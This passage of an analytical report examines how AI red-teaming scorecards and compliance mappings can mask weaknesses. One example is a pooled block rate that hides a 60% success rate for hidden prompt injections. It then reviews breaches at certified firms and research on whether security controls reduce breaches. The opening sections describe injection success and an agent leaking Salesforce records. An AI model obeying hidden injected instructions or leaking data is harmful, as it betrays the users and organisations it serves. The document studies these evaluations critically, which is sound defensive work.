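The pooled result is a comfortable pass, although two in five hidden injections got through. The assistant would have passed with a block rate of 94% even if it had blocked none of the 50 hidden injections. The pooled rate is an average weighted by the number of attempts of each type: 0.95 × 98.9% + 0.05 × 60% = 97%. If the testers had divided their attempts equally between the two types, the same assistant would have scored about 79% and failed. It would pass only if hidden injections made up less than roughly 23% of the attempts. A company can therefore improve its rating by adding easy attacks, and it may do so unintentionally, since direct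 injections are easier to generate in bulk.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate that refers to a particular distribution of attacks. On that view, the 97% would be a reasonable forecast of the average outcome if real attackers hid their instructions 5% of the time. Attackers have no reason to keep to that proportion. They can use whatever works, and in the 2025 competition described earlier, hidden instructions worked several times as often as direct ones. (Fifty attempts are also too few for a precise estimate.)

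The choice of framework determines whether the weakness stays visible. ai-blackteam files direct and hidden injections together under OWASP's first category, Prompt Injection. MITRE ATLAS has separate codes for them, so a scorecard with a block rate for each ATLAS code would show the 60%. Vendors often have finer detail. Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting* breaks down the success rate by type of attack, disguise and kind of harm, and also shows how many attempts each goal took. Against Llama Scout, Tree of Attacks with Pruning needed an average of 25.4 attempts per goal and another method only 8.6. A compliance label doesn't record the number of attempts, which is useful to know because a model that fails after fewer attempts is open to less patient attackers.

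### Coverage figures and overall scores

ai-blackteam's sample scorecard for a Claude model has an overall rating of "92.1% (PASS)", although the tester tried only eight of the ten OWASP categories. The untested ones show N/A and apparently do not lower the score. Data and Model Poisoning gets a PASS because the model blocked all eight attempts. The documentation is fairly candid about what this means: a PASS shows that the model blocks standard attacks, and the user may still want to try adaptive ones, which adjust to the defence they face. The scorecard itself has only the word PASS.

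A category counts as covered after a single attempt, and the coverage percentage depends on how many categories are in the denominator. Dreadnode's documentation gives "17% coverage (1/6 categories)" as an example for the OWASP list, which has ten categories. Dheekonda and colleagues name six OWASP categories when describing the software's automatic labels, which may explain the denominator. If so, 100% coverage would leave out data poisoning, improper output handling, weaknesses in the databases from which models retrieve text, and misinformation.

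ai-blackteam also produces scores for the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, and here the numbers no longer measure what their headings suggest. In the sample output that ai-blackteam provides, NIST's Govern function gets a PASS because the model blocked 165 of 174 attacks, such as attempts to extract personal data. Govern is about an organisation's policies and who is accountable for them. A company with no AI policy and nobody in charge could get the same mark by choosing a model that refuses most bad requests.

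The tool sorts attacks into the AI Act's four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. But the Act assigns those levels mainly by what people use a system for, not by the topic of a prompt. In the sample, the system blocked 138 of 143 "unacceptable" attacks, which counts as another PASS. That group includes attacks on child safety. If one of the five successful attacks reliably produced child sexual abuse material, the product could be illegal under Article 5, whatever its block rate.

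The tool calculates the overall score by averaging the categories, which is another choice that affects the result. The four block rates for the AI Act in the sample average 93%, a PASS. Pooling the 800 attempts behind them would give 89%, which is only ELEVATED. The results differ because the "high risk" category had 493 of the attempts and 73 of the 88 successful attacks, but has the same weight in the average as the "minimal" category, which had 50 attempts. Pooling would be the stricter method here, but it hid the problem in the injection example. An assessor who wants to find weaknesses should look at the worst category before either kind of average.

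### What the exported report contains

According to Dreadnode's *Reports*, the customer chooses which sections to include in the final document, and one section is enough. A report could consist only of coverage bars, without severity ratings, success rates or findings. The customer can choose which frameworks appear and filter the table of findings, for example to show only refusals. The filters do not affect the other sections, which always reflect the whole project, but this is a useful safeguard only if the customer includes those sections. The customer can also replace Dreadnode's logo with its own and export the report as an editable Word file.

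Most of these options are ordinary conveniences, and executives don't want to read 573 findings. But because of them, an auditor should ask for more than the summary. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* describes a PDF for executives without much technical expertise and a spreadsheet of every attempt for security staff. An auditor who receives only the PDF has to trust the company about much of the evidence behind it.

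Some information may be hard to find even in the full record. Dreadnode's table of findings lists the goal, the attack, the score and the kind of harm, and links to the complete conversation. It has no columns for the tool or data that the attack reached, the agent's permissions at the time, or whether anyone has fixed the flaw. For the agent that gave away Salesforce records, a reader would see the attacker's prompt and the leaked data, but would have to work out from the conversation which permission made the leak possible. A company may well track its repairs in another system, but then someone has to connect those records to the compliance record. Dreadnode calls the report a "point-in-time snapshot", and it can remain in an audit file long after the system has changed.

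### The practical case for mapping

Mapping findings still helps people outside the security team understand them. Most compliance officers won't know what "Crescendo with a role-play wrapper" means, but they can at least look up a published description of "Excessive Agency". Mapping to several frameworks also makes sense because no single one is complete. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's list of attacks on machine learning each cover "only slices" of the risks.

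A shared vocabulary works only if people agree on what its terms mean, and the meanings of the OWASP codes are not fully settled. The table shows the names that three sources give to the same codes. Codes starting with LLM come from the OWASP list on language models, and those starting with ASI come from the list on agents. The ASI names in the ai-blackteam column come from that project's guide to OWASP testing.

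| Code | Dreadnode | ai-blackteam | AATMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Insecure Output Handling |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Excessive Agency | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| ASI04 | Insecure Data Handling | Agentic Supply Chain Compromise | Orchestration Hijack |
| ASI05 | Insecure Output Handling | Unexpected Code Execution | Data Exfiltration via Agents |

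AATMF's LLM codes seem to come from an older edition of the list, although its page gives the year as 2025. One ATLAS code is "Exploit Public-Facing Application" in Dreadnode's documentation but "Supply Chain Compromise" in the paper by its staff. A buyer who compares "LLM06" across two reports may be comparing an agent with too much power to a chatbot that reveals secrets. Vendors could largely solve this by printing the full name and edition next to each code.

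Mapping also lets managers and auditors outside the test team see what the testers skipped, because those rows are marked N/A. Such gaps seem to be common. HackerOne surveyed 303 security leaders in early 2026, and Gautam reports that fewer than half of security teams continuously test for prompt injection, the first item on OWASP's list. An empty entry is more informative than a full one in this respect, because it proves that no test took place, while a full entry could represent a single weak attempt.

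Mapping a finding onto a framework may also help secure money for a fix. *Compliance and Standards* says that management might ignore "I hacked the chatbot", while a violation of Article 15 of the AI Act "gets an immediate budget". This is believable, since managers pay attention to what regulators can hold against them. A flaw is more likely to be fixed once there is a budget for it, and if the fix works, the mapping has made people safer even if the label described the flaw poorly.

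The argument works best when the legal claim is true. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, and even when it does, one successful attack won't be enough to prove a violation. The handbook's sample dashboard mislabels Article 15 as the article on technical documentation and marks it "compliant" because the documents are in a folder. Security staff who report violations that don't exist may find it harder to get funding the next time. They could instead say that the flaw would have to be fixed before a certain date, which is less dramatic but should still get a manager's attention.

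The most ambitious argument is for linking findings to repairs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, by three members of the Responsible AI Office at the IT company Infosys, concludes that automated red teaming must "integrate more deeply with governance and compliance frameworks". The reviewers want tests to produce records that auditors can use, support monitoring after a product goes on sale, and connect each finding to its fix and to the relevant requirement. They expect that companies will have to prove under the AI Act that findings led to fixes and that the fixes still hold in later releases. Such a record would also save work, because an engineer who fixes a flaw could update every framework entry attached to it at once, without the spreadsheets that Gautam complains about.

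The reviewers make this case while warning that defences can "pass the test but fail the goal" and that a measured success rate may reflect weaknesses in the judge instead of the system. Their call for integration is a recommendation for future work, not a measured result, but it identifies what mapping would have to add. For the Salesforce records, the label "Sensitive Information Disclosure" would have to lead to an entry that records which permission someone removed, when they removed it, and what happened when a tester tried the attack again.

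## Breaches at firms that held certificates

Companies were collecting security certificates long before anyone mapped a chatbot's failures onto a framework, and many of them have since lost their customers' data. A certified company can suffer a breach for four main reasons:

- The control that should have stopped the attack existed only on paper.
- The control worked as designed but missed this attack.
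- The system changed after the audit.
- The attackers came in through a part of the company that the certificate did not cover.

Large breaches often involve more than one of these, because attackers usually have to get past several controls.

### Target, 2013

In September 2013 an assessor certified that the American retailer Target complied with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. By the end of November, thieves had put malware on most of its tills. They stole about 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

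The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside experts' analyses, so some steps remain uncertain. The thieves began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that could log in to Target's network for billing and project paperwork. They used infected emails to steal Fazio's password at least two months before the breach at Target began, perhaps in the same month that Target got its certificate. From the billing system they reached the tills, possibly through a default account in management software. Their malware then copied card data from each till's memory, where the data was unencrypted.

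Target's certificate covered only the part of its network that handled card payments. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) for remote access to that part. The contractors' billing system was not technically connected to the tills, and a former manager said that Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second proof. The thieves therefore got in through a system that the assessor did not have to examine.

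But the thieves ended up inside the certified part, where PCI DSS required Target to change default accounts and watch critical files for tampering. Target's detection software also raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed the program that would carry the data out. The first alerts came on 30 November, two days before any data left. Target's staff did not act on them and had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. The committee's staff concede that an alert with the generic name "malware.binary" could have looked like a false alarm if the software raised many like it. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December. The detection system Target had bought worked, but the company seems to have put little of its written response procedure into practice.

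### Heartland Payment Systems, 2008

Heartland processed card payments for about 250,000 businesses. In late 2007, attackers got into its corporate network through a flaw in a web form whose code was about eight years old. They used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form so that the database runs them. They then spent almost six months getting into the separate network that processed payments, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed through.

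Assessors certified Heartland under PCI DSS several times while the flaw behind its breach was present, according to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), which relies largely on a talk by the company's chief executive, Robert Carr. The last certificate before the breach was discovered dates from April 2008, when the attackers were probably already in the corporate network. Annual internal and external audits also missed the flaw. Carr concluded that auditors need a wide enough scope to notice when one network offers a way into another. In fairness to the assessors, even the forensic investigator Heartland hired afterwards took six weeks to find the cause.

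Encryption could have protected the data even with the attackers inside, but PCI DSS required it only on public networks. Heartland Payment Systems confirmed in its annual filing that the stolen data was unencrypted and in transit. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010) is the record of a congressional hearing held in March 2009. At the hearing, Michael Jones, the head of IT at the craft retailer Michaels, called the attackers' software almost impossible to detect, but said this would not have mattered if Heartland had encrypted the data. The council that maintains PCI DSS replied that many merchants could not afford internal encryption, and that none of the more than 350 organisations that commented on the standard in 2007 had asked for it.

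### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, one of the three main American credit-reporting agencies, held more certificates than Target or Heartland. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how controls worked over a period, not just on one day. It also advertised an ISO 27001 certificate and an authorisation under FISMA, the law on the security of US government information. The website still made these claims while intruders were stealing the financial profiles of more than 145 million people, according to *Information Security Trust and Outcomes* (Stiles, 2018).

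The intruders used a flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind one of Equifax's consumer websites. Apache's developers had published a fix in March 2017, about two months before the attack began. Equifax's security staff told colleagues to install it within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the affected system. This was a clear case of policy-practice decoupling. (It is also hard to know what the ISO certificate promised, because such a certificate applies only to the parts of an organisation named in its scope, and a logo on a website does not show what those are.)

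### Coupang, 2025

The South Korean online retailer Coupang held ISMS-P, the country's certificate for managing security and personal information, when the data of 33.7 million customers leaked. Coupang said a former employee had used a stolen security key to get the data. If so, the company had probably failed to revoke keys when the people who knew them left.

ISMS-P certification can be grounds for a lower fine, as The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* explains, so Coupang's certificate could have helped it even after the breach. At that point, about 10% of the 263 certified companies had had data breaches, and none had lost its certificate. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's data mega-breaches spur overhaul of data-security certification*, calls the regime "largely box-ticking". The government responded with on-site inspections and a plan to revoke certificates after serious violations,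 such as leaks affecting more than 10 million people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. In June 2026, the privacy regulator fined Coupang about 623 billion won for the breach and for misusing employees' data, as Woo (2026) reports in *Coupang hit with 623 billion won fine over data breach*.

| Breach | Certificate | Way in | What failed |
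|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | PCI DSS, September 2013, payment network only | Contractor's password | Entry point outside the scope; staff did not act on alerts |
| Heartland, 2008 | PCI DSS, April 2008 | Old web form on the corporate network | Audits missed the flaw; PCI DSS did not require internal encryption |
| Equifax, 2017 | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, FISMA authorisation | Web software without the latest fix | Order to install the fix existed only on paper |
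| Coupang, 2025 | ISMS-P | Stolen security key | Probably the withdrawal of access from former staff |

A control can also be in place and still be useless. *Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017) describes a company that protected its card terminals with locks and cameras, as PCI DSS required. The locks were easy to open and the cameras recorded nothing in the dark, because the finance department had refused to pay for better ones. In other cases the certificate itself may be unsound. Critics have made this accusation against Delve, the start-up that handled compliance for the AI software firm LiteLLM.

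None of the four large breaches clearly resulted from a system changing after its audit, although that is the card industry's usual explanation for breaches at certified firms.

### Were the breached firms really compliant?

After the Heartland breach, Visa took the company off its list of compliant service providers. Heartland could keep processing payments under strict conditions while it sought a new certificate, according to the trade magazine Electronic Payments International. *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (Fox Rothschild, 2009) reports that the company announced on 1 May 2009 that it was compliant again, and that Visa relisted it three days later.

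In March 2009 Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, told an industry meeting that "No compromised entity to date has been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach, according to The Green Sheet, another trade magazine. Robert Russo, the director of the PCI council, told Congress the same thing later that month. He compared certification to a fire insurance inspection that correctly finds working smoke detectors and sprinklers in a house. The owner then neglects them, and when the house burns down three months later, the inspector finds dead batteries and no water pressure.

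Firms do fall out of compliance between assessments. Russo's examples included late software updates and staff who stop following the rules for keeping logs, and an assessor who visits once a year will miss much of this. But the explanation fits Heartland badly, because the flaw in the web form was older than any of its PCI DSS certificates. Either the flaw broke the rules and assessors overlooked it several times, or the standard allowed the weakness that let the attackers in. Heartland may have had other gaps that opened after April 2008, but the public can't check. When the committee asked how Heartland had fallen short, Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested asking Heartland.

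A lapse in compliance after the audit is an even worse explanation for the breach at the grocery chain Hannaford, because the thieves were already in its network when it was certified. According to documents that the committee obtained, Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were selling card numbers stolen from its network. It received its PCI DSS certificate the next day.

The bigger problem is that the industry's claim is almost impossible to refute. PCI DSS had more than 225 detailed requirements, and failing any one of them made a company non-compliant. If a company had an independent 99% chance of meeting each requirement on a given day, it would meet all 225 only about 10% of the time (0.99²²⁵ ≈ 0.10). An investigator looking for a violation after a breach would nearly always find one.

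Real compliance rates seem to have been about this low. Stiles cites figures from Verizon, a certified PCI assessor, which found that only 11% of organisations were compliant at an interim check in 2011. At that rate, 89% of breached companies would be non-compliant even if compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and investigators looking at ten breached companies would find none compliant almost a third of the time (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31). By 2017 the compliant share had risen to 55%. Finding ten non-compliant companies in a row would then be strong evidence that non-compliant companies are at greater risk, provided the investigators were as strict with other companies as with breached ones.

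Russo's argument, however, relies only on investigations of companies that were breached. To test the claim, investigators would also have to examine similar companies that had not been breached, ideally without knowing which companies had been. If the breached companies had many more gaps, the industry would have a good argument. Visa makes the more specific claim that the gaps were "major contributors" to every breach it reviewed. Outsiders could check this if they had the investigators' reports.

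The Green Sheet explains that a breached company is supposed to escape the card industry's fines if a forensic audit finds that it was compliant at the time of the breach. No audit had yet made that finding. This doesn't prove that the audits were wrong, but with fines at stake, it is a reason to want someone else to check them.

Even if the industry's claim is true, it is of limited use to customers, who can see whether a company has a certificate but not whether it still follows the rules. At the hearing, Representative Ben Ray Luján said of Russo's burned house that an inadequate sprinkler system would mean the regulator hadn't done its job. Russo told Luján that "the merchant himself" monitors compliance between audits.

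### PECB's claim about ISO 27001

PECB, which sells ISO 27001 training and certification, makes a similar argument for that standard. It looked at the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015 and found that none of the breached companies held an ISO 27001 certificate at the time. It concludes that more companies should get certified and recommends "a registrar like PECB".

PECB's finding is weak evidence, even setting aside its interest in the answer. By PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies in the world were certified at the end of 2014. If 5% of large companies were certified and the certificate did nothing to prevent breaches, there would still be a 60% chance that none of ten breached companies had one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). PECB would need to show that certified companies appeared on the list less often than expected given how few there were.

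PECB also says that some of the breached companies had implemented ISO 27001's requirements without getting an outside certificate, and argues that nobody can tell how well they did it. That is fair, but those companies could equally be evidence that the standard doesn't prevent large breaches. Two years later, Equifax advertised the certificate that PECB recommends.

### Why a list of breaches cannot settle the question

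At the 2009 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Yvette Clarke, asked for hard evidence that PCI DSS had reduced breaches. Russo said the council kept no statistics on breaches, and later pointed to historically low rates of card fraud. But banks and card networks also block suspicious payments, so fraud could fall while breaches rise. Visa's head of fraud control, Joseph Majka, said nobody knows how many breaches the standard has prevented.

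Critics of certification can't answer Clarke's question with a list of breached firms either. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 900 are certified:

| | Firms | Share breached in a year | Breached firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Not certified | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |

Certified firms had a third of the breach risk of uncertified ones. Of the 24 breached firms, 18 (75%) had certificates, compared with 90% of all firms. If certification had made no difference to the risk, about 90% of the breached firms would have been certified, so the lower figure is a good sign. Readers who saw only the 75% figure would probably conclude that certificates are useless.

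The example is close to the situation in 2009, when about 90% of large American merchants had validated their compliance with PCI DSS. Digital Transactions correctly put Target on a "growing list" of companies breached within a year of passing their PCI inspection, but with so many certified companies, the list would have grown even if the standard worked well.

About 26 of South Korea's 263 certified companies had suffered breaches, but that means little without the breach rate among similar uncertified companies, which is missing here too. The comparison would have to allow for size, since a retailer with tens of millions of customers is a more attractive target than a small shop, and for breaches that never come to light or that investigators can't reconstruct. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, decided to accuse the telecoms company KT of obstructing its investigations, and to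 refer LG Uplus, another telecoms company, to investigators for tampering with evidence, including by decommissioning affected servers.

The individual cases show that certification doesn't guarantee safety. They also suggest questions for assessors to ask, such as what happened after the last ten alerts and which outside systems can reach the certified one. But they don't show whether a buyer is safer with a certified supplier than with an uncertified one. Even the threefold difference in the example might not be due to the certificates, because firms that seek them may have had larger security budgets to begin with. Separating the effect of certification from that of budget requires statistical studies of many firms, ideally before and after they adopt a standard.

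## Whether compliance lowers the number of breaches

Researchers have rarely compared certified firms with similar uncertified ones. More often they have studied individual security controls, such as encryption and prompt software updates. These studies still help answer the question, because certification can't do much to prevent breaches if the controls it requires don't work.

Simple comparisons of firms tend to make security controls look harmful. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) studied 993 Israeli firms. Even after adjusting for size and industry, it found that each additional control was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the chance that a firm had to deal with a cyberattack in the past year. The controls are unlikely to have caused the attacks, because firms that attract attackers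 also buy more protection, and many firms buy it only after an attack.

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, published in February 2026, shows this second effect by following the same organisations over time. Those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved their basic controls by the next survey. Minor incidents led to no clear change. A single survey at the end would find good controls and a history of attacks in the same organisations.

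### Hospitals that adopt security for show

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) examined whether decoupling makes security technology less effective. They distinguished symbolic adopters, which install the technology mainly to look responsible, from substantive adopters, which build it into their daily work. American hospitals are a good place to look for the difference because federal rules require them to protect patients' data but give them a lot of freedom over which technology to use and how thoroughly to use it.

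The researchers matched records on more than 5,000 hospitals to 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They had no spending figures, so they counted how many security technologies each hospital had, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners. They couldn't observe whether a hospital used its technology seriously, so they estimated this with a statistical model.

The researchers modelled hospitals as belonging to two hidden groups, with breach risk following a different path over time in each. They used each hospital's breach history to estimate how likely it was to belong to either group. Hospitals tended to fall into the group whose risk rose steeply if they were smaller, older, for-profit or faith-based, belonged to a small chain, or were slow to adopt new technology. The researchers had predicted from organisational theory that such hospitals would adopt security for show, so they called this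 group the symbolic adopters. They had made the same prediction about teaching hospitals, which turned out to belong mostly to the other group.

Angst and colleagues found that having more security technologies was not associated with significantly fewer breaches among either symbolic or substantive adopters, although their introduction says that security investments prevented breaches among substantive adopters only. The extra risk associated with having more technologies grew over the years among symbolic adopters but did not change significantly among substantive adopters.

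The larger problem is that the model used breaches to form the groups, so the rising number of breaches among "symbolic adopters" can't show that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The hospitals' other characteristics are more independent evidence, but they have explanations other than symbolic adoption. Old hospitals tend to have old computer systems, and small ones may have nobody to maintain theirs.

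The symbolic group also seems to have been small. The model predicted that by 2013 its members were 38 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to have a breach that year. Only 2.1% of all hospitals had one, so if the prediction was right, the group could have included at most about 6% of hospitals (0.021 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.06). It may be little more than a set of hospitals with repeated breaches.

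Some of these breaches may not have happened at the hospital they were counted for. When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted it for every hospital in the chain, because most chains keep a shared index of patients. They counted 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson, who did not count this way, found 234 in the same databases.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) examines timing more directly by separating investments that hospitals made before a breach from those made afterwards. Hospitals that invested before they had a breach were less likely to have one later. Pressure from regulators weakened this benefit, so voluntary investment seemed to prevent more breaches than compulsory investment.

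This could be because hospitals under pressure buy whatever will satisfy the regulator. Or hospitals that invest without being told to may be more careful in general. A legal requirement can still be worthwhile even if it works less well than voluntary effort, since many of the hospitals it affects would otherwise have done nothing.

### An attempt to separate cause from effect

Gandal and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many precautions firms take but has no other connection with their incidents. If such a variable exists, researchers can compare firms that differ in it almost as if the precautions had been assigned at random.

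The researchers measured a firm's vigilance by whether it said it had fully implemented a directive that Israel's national cyber agency issued in June 2017. The survey took place in 2020 and 2021 and asked about incidents in the previous 12 months, so firms had had plenty of time to act on the directive. Firms were required to answer, and 81% of those that received the survey did. The researchers could use only the 993 firms that knew of the directive, of which 384 said they had implemented it in full.

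The study focused on six basic controls: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and no unsupported software. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, firms that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. The published results imply that these firms were also about 5.8 points less likely to have dealt with an incident. If the six controls explain all of this difference, having all of them must lower the risk by about 38 points (5.8 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 0.38). For the firms most exposed to attack, the risk would fall from 80% to 42%.

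This effect is large but very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. The estimate also depends heavily on how security is measured. Firms with all six basic controls had on average 18 of the survey's 20 controls, and other firms had 13. When the researchers measured security by the number of controls rather than by whether a firm had all six, going from 13 to 18 lowered the risk by only 23 points, from 81% to 58%.

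The method also requires that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls in the survey. This is doubtful because firms answered only yes or no for each control. A vigilant firm may have the same malware detector as another firm but watch the alerts more closely. The calculation would then attribute the effect of the staff's vigilance to the detector. Gandal and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to be too low, since some firms may have implemented the directive because of an attack. Both errors could be present, and nobody knows which is larger.

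It is also somewhat unclear what the survey measured, because an "incident" could be an attempted attack that security staff had to handle. Only about 10% of firms with incidents reported any harm. A control that stopped every attack at the last moment might not change the count at all.

Before adjustment, 42% of the firms that said they had fully implemented the directive had dealt with an incident, compared with 49% of those that had implemented it partly or not at all. The adjustments reduce the gap only slightly, to the 5.8 points above. This would be a modest but worthwhile benefit from following a document of more than 140 pages, though the firms assessed their own compliance.

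### Which controls go with fewer incidents

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review by Woods and Seymour, looks at controls one by one. It covers 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, with 128 variables between them, and all of them used data from real systems that faced real attackers. The two consistently most effective kinds of control were reducing the number of places where an attacker could get in, for example by closing unused network ports, and installing security updates quickly.

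The insurance broker Marsh did one of these studies by comparing firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. It tested eleven controls, including these six:

| Control | How many times less likely firms with it were to make a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening (switching off or restricting what attackers could use) | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
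| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication came last of the eleven controls, yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of this benefit is lost when a whole organisation adopts it because some accounts and services remain unprotected, as the contractors' logins did at Target. Marsh's clients may also be large firms that face more capable attackers.

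The two studies also measured different things. A second proof of identity can protect an account almost perfectly, but it doesn't protect an unpatched web server, which can also lead to an insurance claim. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, too. The 99% figure may be roughly right for accounts, but we can't infer much from it about how many breaches a firm would avoid.

Research on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows why asking only whether a firm has a control can be misleading. Firms with backups were about as likely to pay as firms without them. Firms that could recover their data paid in 65% of cases, against 84% for the rest. Woods and Seymour rightly call this result somewhat tautological, but an auditor could still learn from it. A firm can prove it has backups with a policy or an invoice, but to prove it can recover its data, it has to restore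 the data while the auditor watches.

The same research contains a clear sign of selection. Firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for firms without it. A login procedure has no obvious effect on whether a firm can rebuild its systems without paying, so firms with this control are probably better at security in general. If so, their better security probably also explains some of the benefits in Marsh's table, because Marsh compared firms on one control at a time without adjusting for the others.

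Size can distort comparisons even more. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A comparison of certified and uncertified firms that doesn't allow for size could therefore mostly reflect differences in size.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

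Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, is the best place to look for an effect of certification itself. It requires only five types of control: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, recalls that the scheme began when government security experts investigated attacks on several large organisations. They concluded that one or more of these controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

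The UK government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the minister for cyber security, Feryal Clark, used this figure to say that "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits. A government press release from February 2026, *Businesses urged to "lock the door" on cyber criminals*, also cites it as proof.

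The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that many certified organisations receive. Anne W doesn't say how many organisations or claims it covers, or whether the insurer compared firms of similar size and industry. She writes that certified organisations are 92% "less likely" to claim, but according to the press release they made 92% "fewer" claims. The latter could compare total claims, which depend on how many organisations were in each group.

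An earlier version of the figure is a little clearer. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. Comparing holders of the same policy is sensible because different policies pay out for different things, but the organisations themselves may still differ.

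They may also differ in how readily they claim. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says on its page *Cyber Liability Insurance* that the free cover is for organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays up to £25,000. A small firm that got this cover with its certificate might forget about it. A firm that bought insurance may have done so because it was expecting trouble.

Firms that join the scheme were probably more careful to begin with. DSIT's consultants asked current and former certificate holders how far they would have put the five controls in place without it, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The consultants suspect that firms overstated this, and they probably did, but the answers are still weak evidence that the scheme transformed careless firms. In another survey, half of certificate holders said they had been targeted in the past year,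 compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. Certificate holders may attract more attacks or be better at noticing them, and the insurance figure doesn't account for either difference.

But selection alone would have to be very strong to explain the whole 92% reduction. Certified organisations claimed at 8% of the rate of the others, which means the others claimed 12.5 times as often. If the certificate did nothing, other differences between the two groups would have to account for that gap, and the largest difference in Marsh's table is only 5.58. A mixture of selection and a real effect is more plausible. If certified organisations would have made 60% fewer claims anyway, the scheme would still have to prevent 80% of the remaining claims to reach 92% (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). All of this assumes that the insurer's figure is sound, which outsiders can't check.

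Requiring every firm in a group to get certified would reduce selection bias, because careless firms would have to take part too. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory across its network of partner firms and reports about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). This is the most encouraging evidence for the scheme, but the figure is the company's own, and IASME gives no comparison with similar firms over the same period.

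The consultants' interviews also show how certification can lead to repairs. Through the scheme, one large business learned that it had 500 to 600 unmonitored machines near the end of their supported life. The insurer Coalition found that firms using unsupported software were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, so replacing those machines probably reduced the risk.

The evaluation did not measure whether certified organisations had fewer breaches, because successful attacks are infrequent and firms may not disclose them. It relied instead on surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, without matching the two groups in detail. In December 2025 the government was asked in Parliament how many organisations that reported incidents had adopted the scheme beforehand. The minister replied that the government knows which organisations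 are certified but has no data on whether they reported incidents (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*). The government relies on the 92% figure instead.

### Protection on paper

An even higher figure for Cyber Essentials comes from a study of hypothetical firms. Such and colleagues (2019) modelled the networks of four small firms and drew 200 real software vulnerabilities at random from a list of about 10,000. The scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that would have affected at least one firm. According to DSIT, the controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%.

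Woods and Seymour expect the real protection to be well below 98.5%. The calculation assumes that firms install updates promptly, but they often don't, as at Equifax. Attackers also exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities, and they prefer the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. If the 1.5% that the controls miss includes one of these, a firm could score 98.5% and still be easy to break into. A chatbot's block rate against a large set of standard prompts has the same weakness.

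The study does show that the five controls are clearly relevant to common vulnerabilities. But this is evidence about the scheme's design, and the insurance data are evidence about the firms that joined it. Neither shows how many breaches a typical firm would avoid by getting certified.

### When worse firms seek the certificate

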